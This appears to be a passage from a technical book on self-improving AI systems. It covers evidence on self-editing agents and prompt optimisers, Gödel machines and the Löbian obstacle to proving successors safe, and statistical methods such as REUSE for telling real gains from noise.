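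| SWE-bench run | Highest real score | Median highest score in simulation | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among unaimed edits is therefore enough to produce the observed rise. This doesn't prove that such selection caused the rise, because the simulation's settings come from the runs it reproduces, and its ranges for the first two rows are wide enough to fit many other outcomes. The match in the last row was nearly guaranteed, because the edits in that run have no real effect in the simulation.

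The run without an archive puts an upper bound on how much the average edit can have helped. It kept every working child, so even small gains would have accumulated over 80 rounds. An average gain of more than about half a point per edit is hard to reconcile with the run's peak of 23 per cent.

The gap between the first two rows can also be explained without better diagnosis. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent edited its descendants, so selection had more candidates to choose from. Producing working agents more often may or may not count as being a better improver.

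### Feedback with the wrong answers

Prompt optimisation gives another reason to doubt that feedback works by identifying the fault. One popular family of methods treats criticism of a prompt as a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. In the textual version, a language model compares an answer with the correct one, explains how the answer should improve, works out how to change the prompt to achieve that, and rewrites it.

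In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong answer keys make optimised prompts worse, as they should if the gradient analogy held. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. They replaced the correct answers in the feedback with incorrect ones, optimised the prompts, and scored the results on separate questions with the true answers. Accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of the three datasets.

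This doesn't prove that the answers don't matter. The simpler set-up, where each new prompt replaced the last, had 30 trials per condition. With that many, a large drop had a 79 per cent chance of reaching significance in any one comparison, and a modest drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The other set-up, where the loop generated three prompts at a time and kept the best only if it beat the current one, had five trials per condition. The chance of detecting even a large drop there was 12 per cent, so those results provide very little evidence.

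Melcer and colleagues think the optimised prompts improve mostly through general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid answering "unknown", or be brief enough to stay within the length limit. An improver can work out such advice from a failed attempt even if the answer key is wrong. But leaving the answers out entirely reduced accuracy on the logic puzzles, perhaps because even a wrong answer shows what form an answer should take.

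The attempts also seem to carry information. Asking the model to improve a prompt without any examples raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions, but feedback from examples worked better on the arithmetic questions and the logic puzzles. In one exploratory test on the arithmetic questions, wrong answers did harm when the loop also used them to decide which prompts to keep. A bad development signal may therefore do more damage in selecting prompts than in diagnosing problems.

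### Hitting the target and losing points

Melcer and colleagues measured accuracy on new questions, but not whether an edit repaired the failure that prompted it. Two controlled studies by a single author measured both. They used models of about 4 billion parameters, much weaker than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so stronger improvers might do better.

In the first study, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions. The same model then acted as the improver: given one of its failures, drawn at random, and the correct answer, it wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions. The revision had to be general and leave out the question and its answer. The original instructions had three lines: think briefly, finish with a line that begins "Answer:", and give a letter for multiple-choice questions. The model scored 79.4 per cent with these original instructions.

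This time the revised instructions repaired the targeted failure in 14 of 27 cases (51.9 per cent), compared with 27.4 per cent of the other failures. Yet the score fell by 19.0 points on average, and only 4 of the 27 revisions beat the original.

The average revision repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. The system started with 37 failures and 143 correct answers, so a revision had to repair failures at nearly four times the rate at which it broke correct answers to avoid lowering the score. Any improver faces this problem as its system gets better, because correct answers increasingly outnumber the failures left to repair.

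Most of the damage had little to do with reasoning. In 58 per cent of the broken cases, the model ran out of space before answering, used the wrong format or left out the answer line. The improver had often rewritten the line that controlled length and format while trying to fix something else. Revisions that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26.0, although the improver chose whether to rewrite it, so the two groups were not randomly assigned. When the scoring accepted other formats and allowed longer answers, the average loss was 9.8 points.

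Rewriting without seeing a failure was probably worse. The model's three revisions of this kind lost 35.4 points on average. Three cases are too few for a firm comparison, but the result is consistent with failures giving the improver some useful guidance.

### Planted faults

The same study included deliberately faulty instructions. One added rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another was to write counts in words, although the answer key used digits. The model ignored a third rule. The score dropped to 53.3 per cent, with 84 failures, and the improver could now remove the cause of many of them.

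Revisions repaired 60.7 per cent of targets and 24.4 per cent of other failures, and this time the score rose by 5.4 points on average. Of 28 revisions, 21 beat the faulty original. The benefit also spread to similar questions, with other failures in the target's category repaired 21.1 percentage points more often than failures in other categories. No such spread had been detectable with the unaltered instructions.

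The improver attributed five of six rounding failures to the use of the rounding rule and restricted the rule, which repaired the target. But in 12 attempts it never removed the effect of the number-words rule. In six of those attempts, it wrongly diagnosed the model as having disobeyed the rule. The model had obeyed by writing "five" and lost the mark for doing so. Two revisions stated the harmful rule more firmly. A confident diagnosis can therefore identify the right line but recommend the opposite of the correct change. This reading of the diagnoses is exploratory, and the paper credits it to an AI assistant in one passage and to He in another.

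### Does the relevant failure help?

For the second study, He wrote down the hypotheses and analysis in advance and scored the revisions on questions the improver had not seen. The improver could no longer edit the format instructions. When Qwen revised unaltered instructions, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points, far less than before. The two studies also differ in other ways, so protecting the format instructions may not fully explain the smaller loss.

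The study kept the target failure the same and gave the improver either that failure or a different one from the same category as evidence. The table shows how much more often the improver repaired the target when given the target itself.

| System | Extra repairs (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 8.5 to 31.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7 | −0.6 to 14.0 |
| Tool-using agent | −0.8 | −5.3 to 3.6 |

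Only the result for Qwen is significant. The tool-using agent showed no effect because questions of the same kind failed for the same reason, so a neighbouring failure was as informative as the target. This agent answers questions about a shop by writing short programs, and the functions those programs call contained planted bugs. One function read only the first page of a customer's orders, much as the invoice agent's retriever fetched only five invoices.

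Seeing an unrelated failure helped the improver much less. When it could edit only the faulty function, it repaired the target 56 per cent of the time after seeing the target itself, 54 per cent after seeing a similar failure and 17 per cent after seeing an unrelated one. The feedback therefore guided the edits towards a cause that similar failures share, rather than towards a single task.

### Knowing where to edit

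In those trials, the experimenter used knowledge of the bug to choose the function, and that information helped. With the target as evidence, edits confined to the right place raised accuracy on new questions by 11.2 points, versus 4.4 points when the improver could rewrite everything.

Where the improver could edit sometimes mattered more than which failure it was shown. In the second study, Qwen's instructions had one section for each category of question, and a planted rounding rule affected the arithmetic questions. When the improver was shown an unrelated failure but could edit only the arithmetic section, its revisions corrected the answers to 65 per cent of the new questions that Qwen had got wrong because of the rule. When it was shown the same failure but could rewrite all the instructions, its revisions corrected 8 per cent.

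A real improver has to find for itself where to make the change, as Recuris does. In a test of a simple version, the model named the section to change, edited only that section and made up to three attempts. It kept the first attempt that did no worse than the parent on a separate development set. For Qwen, this gained 2.5 points more on new questions than an unrestricted rewrite. For Phi-4-mini, it made no detectable difference, although the development-set check reduced the number of correct answers that its edits turned wrong. Phi's scores are also unstable. Changing only the spacing in its instructions moved its accuracy by between −1.7 and +4.2 points, as much as some of the effects under study.

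When he ran the edits over several rounds, the advantage of a narrow edit disappeared even for Qwen. His eight-step loops kept a revision whenever its development score did not fall, and he compared them with the prompt optimiser GEPA at a similar budget. Starting from the instructions with the rounding rule, the loop with unrestricted rewrites gained an average of 14.5 points on new questions, the loop with narrow edits 13.3 and GEPA 14.4. All three did it by removing the rule. Starting from the unaltered instructions, they gained almost nothing, with average changes of +0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 points respectively. These averages come from eight runs of each loop and four of GEPA per starting point. The rule was the only planted fault and an obvious one, so the methods might still differ on harder problems.

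## Can a change be proved better before it is adopted?

In the loops described so far, the only way to find out whether an edit helped was to run the edited system. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), would instead prove mathematically that an edit helps before adopting it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but uses tests instead of a proof.

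### How the Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer running a program *p* with two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of *p*, which can include rewrites of the searcher itself. The machine's life consists of time steps up to a last step *T*, and its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

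*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave. The machine could have used the time it spends on proofs to earn reward.

The program contains a list of axioms, statements that the searcher accepts without proof. Besides ordinary mathematics, they cover four things:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
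- the program, meaning the exact contents of memory at the start, including the code of *p*
- the environment, meaning whatever is known about how the world responds to the machine's actions
- the utility, meaning which inputs count as reward, what actions cost and what the overall goal is

A program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own text.

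The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines or a reading of the machine's current memory, so no invalid step can enter. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite. The machine adopts the rewrite once a proof ends in a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

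*u*(switch at *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at *t*₁)

The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching programs take time.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose switching now would yield an expected total reward of 110, while continuing to search would yield 150. The target theorem for the present rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and will keep searching.

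Schmidhuber calls an adopted rewrite "globally optimal" because switching to it has higher expected utility than waiting for anything the searcher might find later. This optimality is relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and searcher. The new program need not be the best possible one, and a machine that never finds a proof keeps its original program. The same test protects the machine's goal, since the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the switch has higher expected utility under the current one.

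The design supplies all three capabilities of a self-improving system. The axioms give the machine an exact textual representation of itself and the rules by which its instructions work. From these, it has to prove what each part does and what would happen if that part changed. The representation is causally connected to the machine in both directions, because the searcher can turn the machine's current memory contents into a line of a proof, and a rewrite can change that memory. The target theorem distinguishes real gains from apparent ones.

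Proof search replaces diagnosis. The searcher tries proof techniques in a systematic order until one proves that some rewrite helps, without waiting for a failure or looking for a bottleneck. The proof might establish that one subroutine takes most of the running time, but it doesn't have to.

### Missing proofs and false axioms

Without a diagnosis to guide it, the search can take an extremely long time. The searcher gives each proof technique a probability, lower for longer techniques, and divides running time in proportion. In a language with ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Schmidhuber proves that the search needs at most a constant multiple of the steps the technique itself needs, but here the constant is around 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, the search could take about 3,000 years for each step of the technique. The machine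 could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof justifying the change. Adding useful theorems to the axioms would help, but Schmidhuber leaves open which ones to add.

Some improvements can't be proved to be improvements. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The target theorem for a change can be one of these statements, and the machine then ignores the change. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't prove such improvements either. But people often adopt changes they have only tested, and the machine can do this only if its axioms let it prove from the test results that the change raises expected utility.

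False axioms are a different problem, because a machine can use them to construct a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. Suppose the invoice agent were a Gödel machine with an axiom that every invoice in the archive has a date. It might prove that a retriever that searches only by date is faster and finds the same invoices. After the rewrite, it would miss every undated invoice.

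Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. He recommends axioms about probabilities, which a surprising observation doesn't necessarily contradict. These can also be wrong, for example if they rule out how the environment actually behaves.

### Why no test accepts exactly the improvements

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Beating a given parent's score meets both conditions if at least one program can do it.

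In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as a procedure that decides whether a candidate program is better than the current one. For any gate, they construct a candidate that it misjudges. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. The candidate obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, and runs the gate on that text. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has approved a program no better than the current one. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has turned down an improvement. The same limit applies to gates that use random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time.

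If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine never adopts a change that isn't an improvement, but it rejects some changes that are. Moser and colleagues show that any test that requires a proof of improvement misses infinitely many real improvements. In their example, proving that the child is better requires proving that the parent never outputs 1. The parent may never output 1 because it runs forever, and no proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

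Schmidhuber thinks that Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its life. Moser and colleagues partly support him. If a gate considers a finite list of candidates and runs each for a fixed number of steps, it can identify exactly those that score higher within that limit. A candidate designed to run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the gate predicts no longer works, because running the gate takes longer than the limit.

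This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of programs in which that score rises while true performance falls. Given ten tasks, the original program solves them all, but too slowly to score any points. Each successor solves one more task in time but one fewer overall. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5 and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 10 to 5. Testing the programs with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

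### The Löbian obstacle

Proof is also difficult when the successor will itself act on proofs. Suppose a machine takes an action only if a proof system *S* proves the action safe, and it is designing a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same *S*. The machine can't predict everything the successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. It has to prove that any action *S* proves safe really is safe.

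Let φ be the statement that some action is safe, and let □φ mean "*S* proves φ". For every such φ, the machine needs *S* to prove

□φ → φ

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *S* can prove this only if it can already prove φ itself. A short derivation uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *S* proves □φ → φ.
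2. Add "not φ" to *S* as an axiom, and call the larger system *S*′. Since φ would be true if *S* proved it, *S*′ proves that *S* does not prove φ.
3. If *S* does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to it causes no contradiction. So *S*′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *S*′ must then be inconsistent.
5. "Not φ" therefore contradicts *S*, which means that *S* proves φ.

If *S* proved □φ → φ for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A machine that relies only on proofs in a sound system therefore can't give general approval to a successor that uses the same system, though it can still approve one whose actions it can check individually.

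*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't verify its current reasoning in this way either. This affects Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. A faster search is valuable only if the rewrites it leads to are good, and the machine seems unable to prove in general that the theorems it will rely on are true. It may be easier to prove the value of a faster problem solver, which earns reward directly.

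### Ways round the obstacle

The entry *Tiling agents* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Researchers who study tiling look for agents that can justify each step.

One simple method is to give each successor a weaker proof system that its maker can prove sound, but every generation then loses some reasoning power. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the Löbian obstacle, constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and their power never falls below a chosen level. For a single machine that modifies itself, *Paradoxes of rational agency* raises the possibility of restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Such a machine would lose the Gödel machine's freedom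 to rewrite any part of its program.

Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is a system's reasoning about a successor smarter than itself. The system can't predict all of its successor's actions, because it would then already be as smart, so it has to reason about them in general terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) treats formal proof as the best available model of such reasoning, but says real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results so far apply only to limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold instead of searching for the best one.

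Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this. The paper derives Löb's theorem from three rules, one of which is that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. A logic that still lets agents reason about themselves must therefore weaken at least one of these rules.

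A system could also accept less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so it gives up any guarantee of global optimality. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had noted earlier that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind. Such an agent expects its successor to do well but has no proof that it will.

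### A system that demands proofs

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes a working system with part of the design. Like 3-Lisp, it lets a program change its own interpreter, including the rule for applying a function to its arguments. But each change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result. Lean, a proof checker, verifies the proof.

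In Amin's example, the change makes a number act as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects another change, which would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it is a conservative extension. The rules for accepting changes can also change, if the interpreter one level up approves.

Amin expects language models to propose changes and write the proofs. Unreliable models would not make the system unsafe in this respect, because Lean would reject a faulty proof. However, the proofs establish only that a change does not harm existing programs, not whether anyone benefits from using numbers as multiplication instructions.

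### Better search or a wider range of tasks?

Even when every answer is checked exactly, a system can improve in different ways. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more easily from becoming able to solve tasks that were previously out of reach. A system's "native reach" is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass the check with the system's default permissions and aids. Its "closure frontier" is the set for which some solution would pass with any permissions and aids the rules allow.

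Lu proves that a successor's native reach stays inside the old frontier if two conditions hold. First, the successor's checker accepts no task that the old checker would have refused given the same record of evidence. Second, the old rules permitted every record that the successor uses by default. So if a successor natively solves a task outside the old frontier, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

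Lu demonstrates the distinction with small programs that combine four or eight binary inputs. The inputs feed into a tree whose nodes compute AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). A repair agent starts with AND at every node and edits the nodes until the program's outputs match a target table. With eight inputs and all seven nodes open to editing, the agent can reach 3⁷ = 2,187 different targets.

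An agent that tried candidates blindly needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. Another agent remembered the inputs on which earlier candidates had failed, skipped any candidate that would fail on them too, and needed only 10.42 calls. Both agents could reach the same 2,187 targets, so the feedback improved the search without widening the range of tasks. Lu warns that the saving in computation may not be as large, because the agent still has to examine the candidates it skips.

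Changing the permissions widened the range of targets the agent could reach. When it could edit only the four nodes next to the inputs, it could reach only 81. Lu proves that one target is impossible, however good the search, as long as the top node remains AND. This target must output 1 whenever either half of the inputs is all 1s. If the first half is all 1s and the second all 0s, the second half of the tree sends a 0 to the top node, because AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both their inputs are 0. AND then outputs 0, but the target requires 1.

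The exact check takes a lot of computation because the number of rows in the table doubles with each extra input. Eight inputs give 256 rows, and 30 give more than a billion. Lu also requires separate evidence for choosing a successor, since one that provably can solve a new task may still do no better in use, and one with a higher score may still be unable to solve new kinds of task.

### What can be proved today?

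Proof is most practical for changes that should not alter a program's behaviour. Chip designers use formal equivalence checking to compare an optimised circuit with the original. A solver checks whether any input would make the two circuits produce different outputs. If it proves that none would, the designers can replace the original with the optimised circuit. The solver analyses the circuits' logic instead of trying every input, which would be infeasible for a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers and so has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

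Similar tools compare a program with its optimised version. By Rice's theorem, no tool can do this correctly for every pair of programs, so some comparisons will be inconclusive.

Equivalence checking suits what Yampolskiy calls efficiency gains, but it doesn't prove that the new program is faster. Developers usually measure speed, though a proof is sometimes possible. Schmidhuber discusses HSEARCH, an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that looks for programs proven to compute the required function within a stated time. It runs the program with the shortest proven time limit. HSEARCH takes at most slightly longer than the fastest program with such proofs, plus a fixed amount of time that may be enormous.

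In today's agents, these methods apply mainly to the harness and to the code that runs or trains the model. An improver might prove, for example, that a retriever with an index returns the same invoices as one that scans the whole archive. Amdahl's law would then limit how much the faster retriever could speed up the agent. Proof is harder when a change meant only to improve speed also alters the results slightly. A new tile size for matrix multiplication, for instance, can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of many calculations, this can change the last digits, and a proof then has to show that the difference is small enough to ignore.

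Gains in utility are harder to prove because the outputs must change. Suppose the improver raises the invoice agent's limit from five documents to 20. It could prove that the new retriever returns every matching invoice in the index when there are 20 or fewer. Proving that the agent will answer more questions correctly would also require reliable axioms about which questions people will ask and how the language model will handle the extra documents, and nobody has these.

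Proving higher utility is feasible when a precise specification defines every correct answer, as Lu's tables do. Most of the work people give to agents has no such specification, so evidence of a gain has to come from running the parent and child on a sample of tasks.

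## How can a real gain be told from luck?

A sample of tasks can make a child look better than its parent when it isn't. Suppose the invoice agent can answer half of all the questions that people might ask. On 60 questions drawn at random it will get 30 right on average, but 26 or 34 would be unremarkable. The standard error, which is the typical size of such chance deviations, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065

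or 6.5 percentage points. A self-improvement loop makes many comparisons this noisy and keeps the winners.

### Progress without improvement

As Chen and colleagues showed for 99 useless proposals, a loop that accepts every new best score reports progress even when nothing improves. Their result covers any number of such proposals, *N*. If the errors in the scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each of the first *i* systems, including the starting one, is equally likely to have the highest score, so the *i*-th system sets a new record with probability 1/*i*. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accepted proposals:

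1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

The reported gain is the best score minus the starting system's score. If the errors are normally distributed, the starting system's error is zero on average, but the highest of 100 errors is on average 2.51 standard errors above zero. For a test of 60 tasks at 50 per cent success, this gives:

| Useless proposals | Accepted on average | Reported gain in standard errors | Reported gain in points |
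|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98 | 13 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 21 |

With 99 useless proposals, the loop would report a rise from about 50 to about 66 per cent.

Real loops usually test every version on the same tasks, which makes the errors correlated. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, every score is too high, and this shared error cancels when the loop compares versions. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the false gain for 99 proposals falls from 16 points to about 11. With perfect correlation, the loop would accept nothing. But an improver that adapts its proposals to earlier scores can increase the false gain. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not a limit.

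They also recommend measuring the false gain directly with a null control, which means running the same loop again with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. If several such runs typically show a gain of 9 points, a real run that shows 10 is weak evidence of improvement.

### How large a test is large enough?

Suppose the parent solves 50 per cent of tasks and the child would solve 52 per cent. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference. If the two versions attempt separate samples of tasks, the number of tasks for each version is

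*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02²

which is about 9,800. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the gain, so large gains are much cheaper to detect. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent needs only about 385 tasks per version. With 60 tasks per version, the evaluator could reliably detect only a gain of about 24 points.

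Giving both versions the same tasks usually helps, because tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise to the comparison. If the versions get different results on a share *d* of the tasks, the evaluator needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − 0.02²) / 0.02²

If the two versions' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, about 3,900 tasks are enough. The versions then make 7,800 attempts in total instead of 19,600. If their successes were unrelated, their outcomes would differ on half of the tasks and pairing would save no attempts.

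The evaluator can check a paired result with a sign test. Suppose that, of 60 tasks, the child solves 9 that the parent failed and fails 3 that the parent solved. If the versions were equally good, each of these 12 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the child would win nine or more of them 7.3 per cent of the time. This gain of 10 percentage points is not significant at the 5 per cent level. A split of ten to two, a gain of 13 points, would be significant, because the child would win ten or more by chance 1.9 per cent of the time.

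Language models give different answers from run to run, so the evaluator can also repeat each task with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Repeating tasks averages out this randomness, but not the luck of which tasks are in the test. Suppose the agent solves half of the tasks 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time. With 60 tasks, ten attempts at each would reduce the standard error of the agent's score from 6.5 percentage points, with one attempt each, to 4.2, but no number of attempts would bring it below 3.9.

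### Wearing out a test

An audit on fresh tasks removes the effect of selection. But if developers then use the audit scores to choose between versions, they reintroduce that effect and need more fresh tasks to get an unbiased score.

Reusing a test is especially risky when later proposals depend on earlier results. Suppose a program guesses the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions without seeing the answer key, then changes a different answer each round and keeps the change if the score rises. After 60 rounds it has a perfect score, but it has learned nothing that would help it answer a 61st question. Hiding the scores would not prevent this if the program could still see which changes were accepted, because each decision reveals the answer to one question.

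In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a method that limits how much developers learn about hidden test data each time they use it. The method compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. A developer can therefore discover that a version has overfitted the training data without learning enough to overfit the hidden data.

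The Ladder, a method from the same year for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. The guessing program would then get no information from changing one answer at a time.

Benchmarks may become unreliable more slowly than these examples suggest. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, both on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and in Kaggle competitions.

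### A promotion rule with a guarantee

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a promotion rule called REUSE for loops that keep using one fixed test. The user chooses an error level α, such as 5 per cent. With probability at least 1 − α, every change that the rule accepts during the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task from which the test was drawn. Each round has four steps:

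1. The improver proposes *K* candidates, using development data and the rule's earlier decisions.
2. REUSE runs the parent and the candidates on the same test tasks and applies the sign test to each candidate.
3. It promotes a candidate only if the result would be rare enough by chance. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
4. The improver learns which candidate won, if any, but sees no scores.

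Since the improver sees only these decisions, it is possible to count everything it could have learned from the test. Suppose the loop has reached round *t* with *p* promotions so far. Those promotions could have happened in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, where C counts the ways of choosing *p* rounds from *t* − 1, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. Each possible history would lead to particular candidates, whatever the test tasks were, so an ordinary sign test of those candidates is valid. REUSE divides α among all the comparisons that could arise under all possible histories. The share for one comparison is

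δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

These shares add up to no more than α. With eight candidates per round and α at 5 per cent, δ is 0.0016 in the first round. By round 10, after two promotions, it is about two in a billion. REUSE uses part of each share for the sign test and the rest to calculate a lower bound on the gain. Adding the bounds for all promoted changes gives a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement.

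The guarantee requires that the test tasks be a random sample that played no part in development, and that only the promotion decisions reach the improver. A public benchmark that was in the language model's training data would violate the first requirement.

Sun and colleagues tried the rule on programs that predict whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with a test of 2,000 examples and 30 times with a test of 10,000. They measured the real gains on 50,000 examples that no method had used. The first three columns of numbers below are for the smaller test.

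| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | Share that were false | Real gain (points) | Real gain with larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Population search, modelled on AlphaEvolve | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Divide the 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 6.90 |
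| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions in its 60 runs. By itself, this result is compatible with up to about 5 per cent of runs containing one. The equal division also made none, but it gained far less than REUSE on the smaller test. The smaller gain is surprising because REUSE requires stronger evidence than the equal division for most of the 200 rounds. REUSE requires weaker evidence in the earliest rounds, when large improvements are probably easiest to find, which may explain part of the difference. On the larger test, the two rules performed almost equally well.

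### The price of strictness

Keeping the best score led to 75 false promotions on the smaller test, yet the final systems were as good as those from REUSE. The false promotions probably did little harm because most were small and later changes could make up for them. REUSE did make the reported gain more accurate. The reused test overstated the final gain by 0.43 points when the loop kept the best score, and by 0.05 with REUSE. Developers who can easily reverse a bad change may therefore prefer a lenient rule followed by one good audit, while a strict rule is more useful when a bad change would be hard to undo.

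Strict rules also reject small real gains. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of test tasks and *d* is again the share of tasks on which the two versions differ. With 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, α at 5 per cent and a fifth of outcomes differing, this is 3.8 points in the first round. By round 10, after two promotions, it is 6.4 points, so REUSE would usually reject a real gain of 2 points. Bringing the limit down to 2 points in that round would take about 21,000 tasks, compared with 3,900 for a single planned comparison.

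Sun and colleagues prove that, for one class of promotion rules, the evidence required for promotion must keep growing as the loop continues. If it grows too slowly, an improver that sees only the promotion decisions can make a false promotion nearly certain.

Developers can detect smaller gains by using development data to choose one candidate per round and testing only that one. In the example, this reduces the smallest detectable gain in round 10 from 6.4 to 5.4 points. They can also combine several small changes into one candidate whose total gain is large enough to detect. But then they cannot tell from the test which changes helped, and they may accept a harmful change along with the good ones.

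### How much noise is too much?

The loops that kept the best score improved even though about a fifth of their promotions were false. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a condition, called the Variance Inequality, under which a noisy loop improves on average. In this loop, a generator produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and an updater uses the scores to change the system. Both generation and verification add noise, because the outputs vary by chance and the scores contain errors. The condition requires the combined noise to be small enough compared with the useful signal. How small it must be depends on the size of each update and on how sharply performance curves as the system changes.

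A simplified version with a single adjustable number shows the reasoning. Let *G* be the slope of true performance, meaning how fast it rises as the number increases. Each update changes the number by η(ρ*G* + noise), where η is the step size and ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with true performance. Let *A* and *B* be the variances of the noise from generation and verification, which are independent here, and let *L* be the greatest curvature. The expected gain is then at least

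ηρ*G*² − ½*L*η²(ρ²*G*² + *A* + *B*)

The loop improves on average whenever this expression is positive. Halving the step size halves the first term but divides the second by four, so small steps can compensate for a lot of noise, but they also slow progress. They don't help if the verifier's scores are unrelated to true performance, because ρ is then zero and so is the first term.

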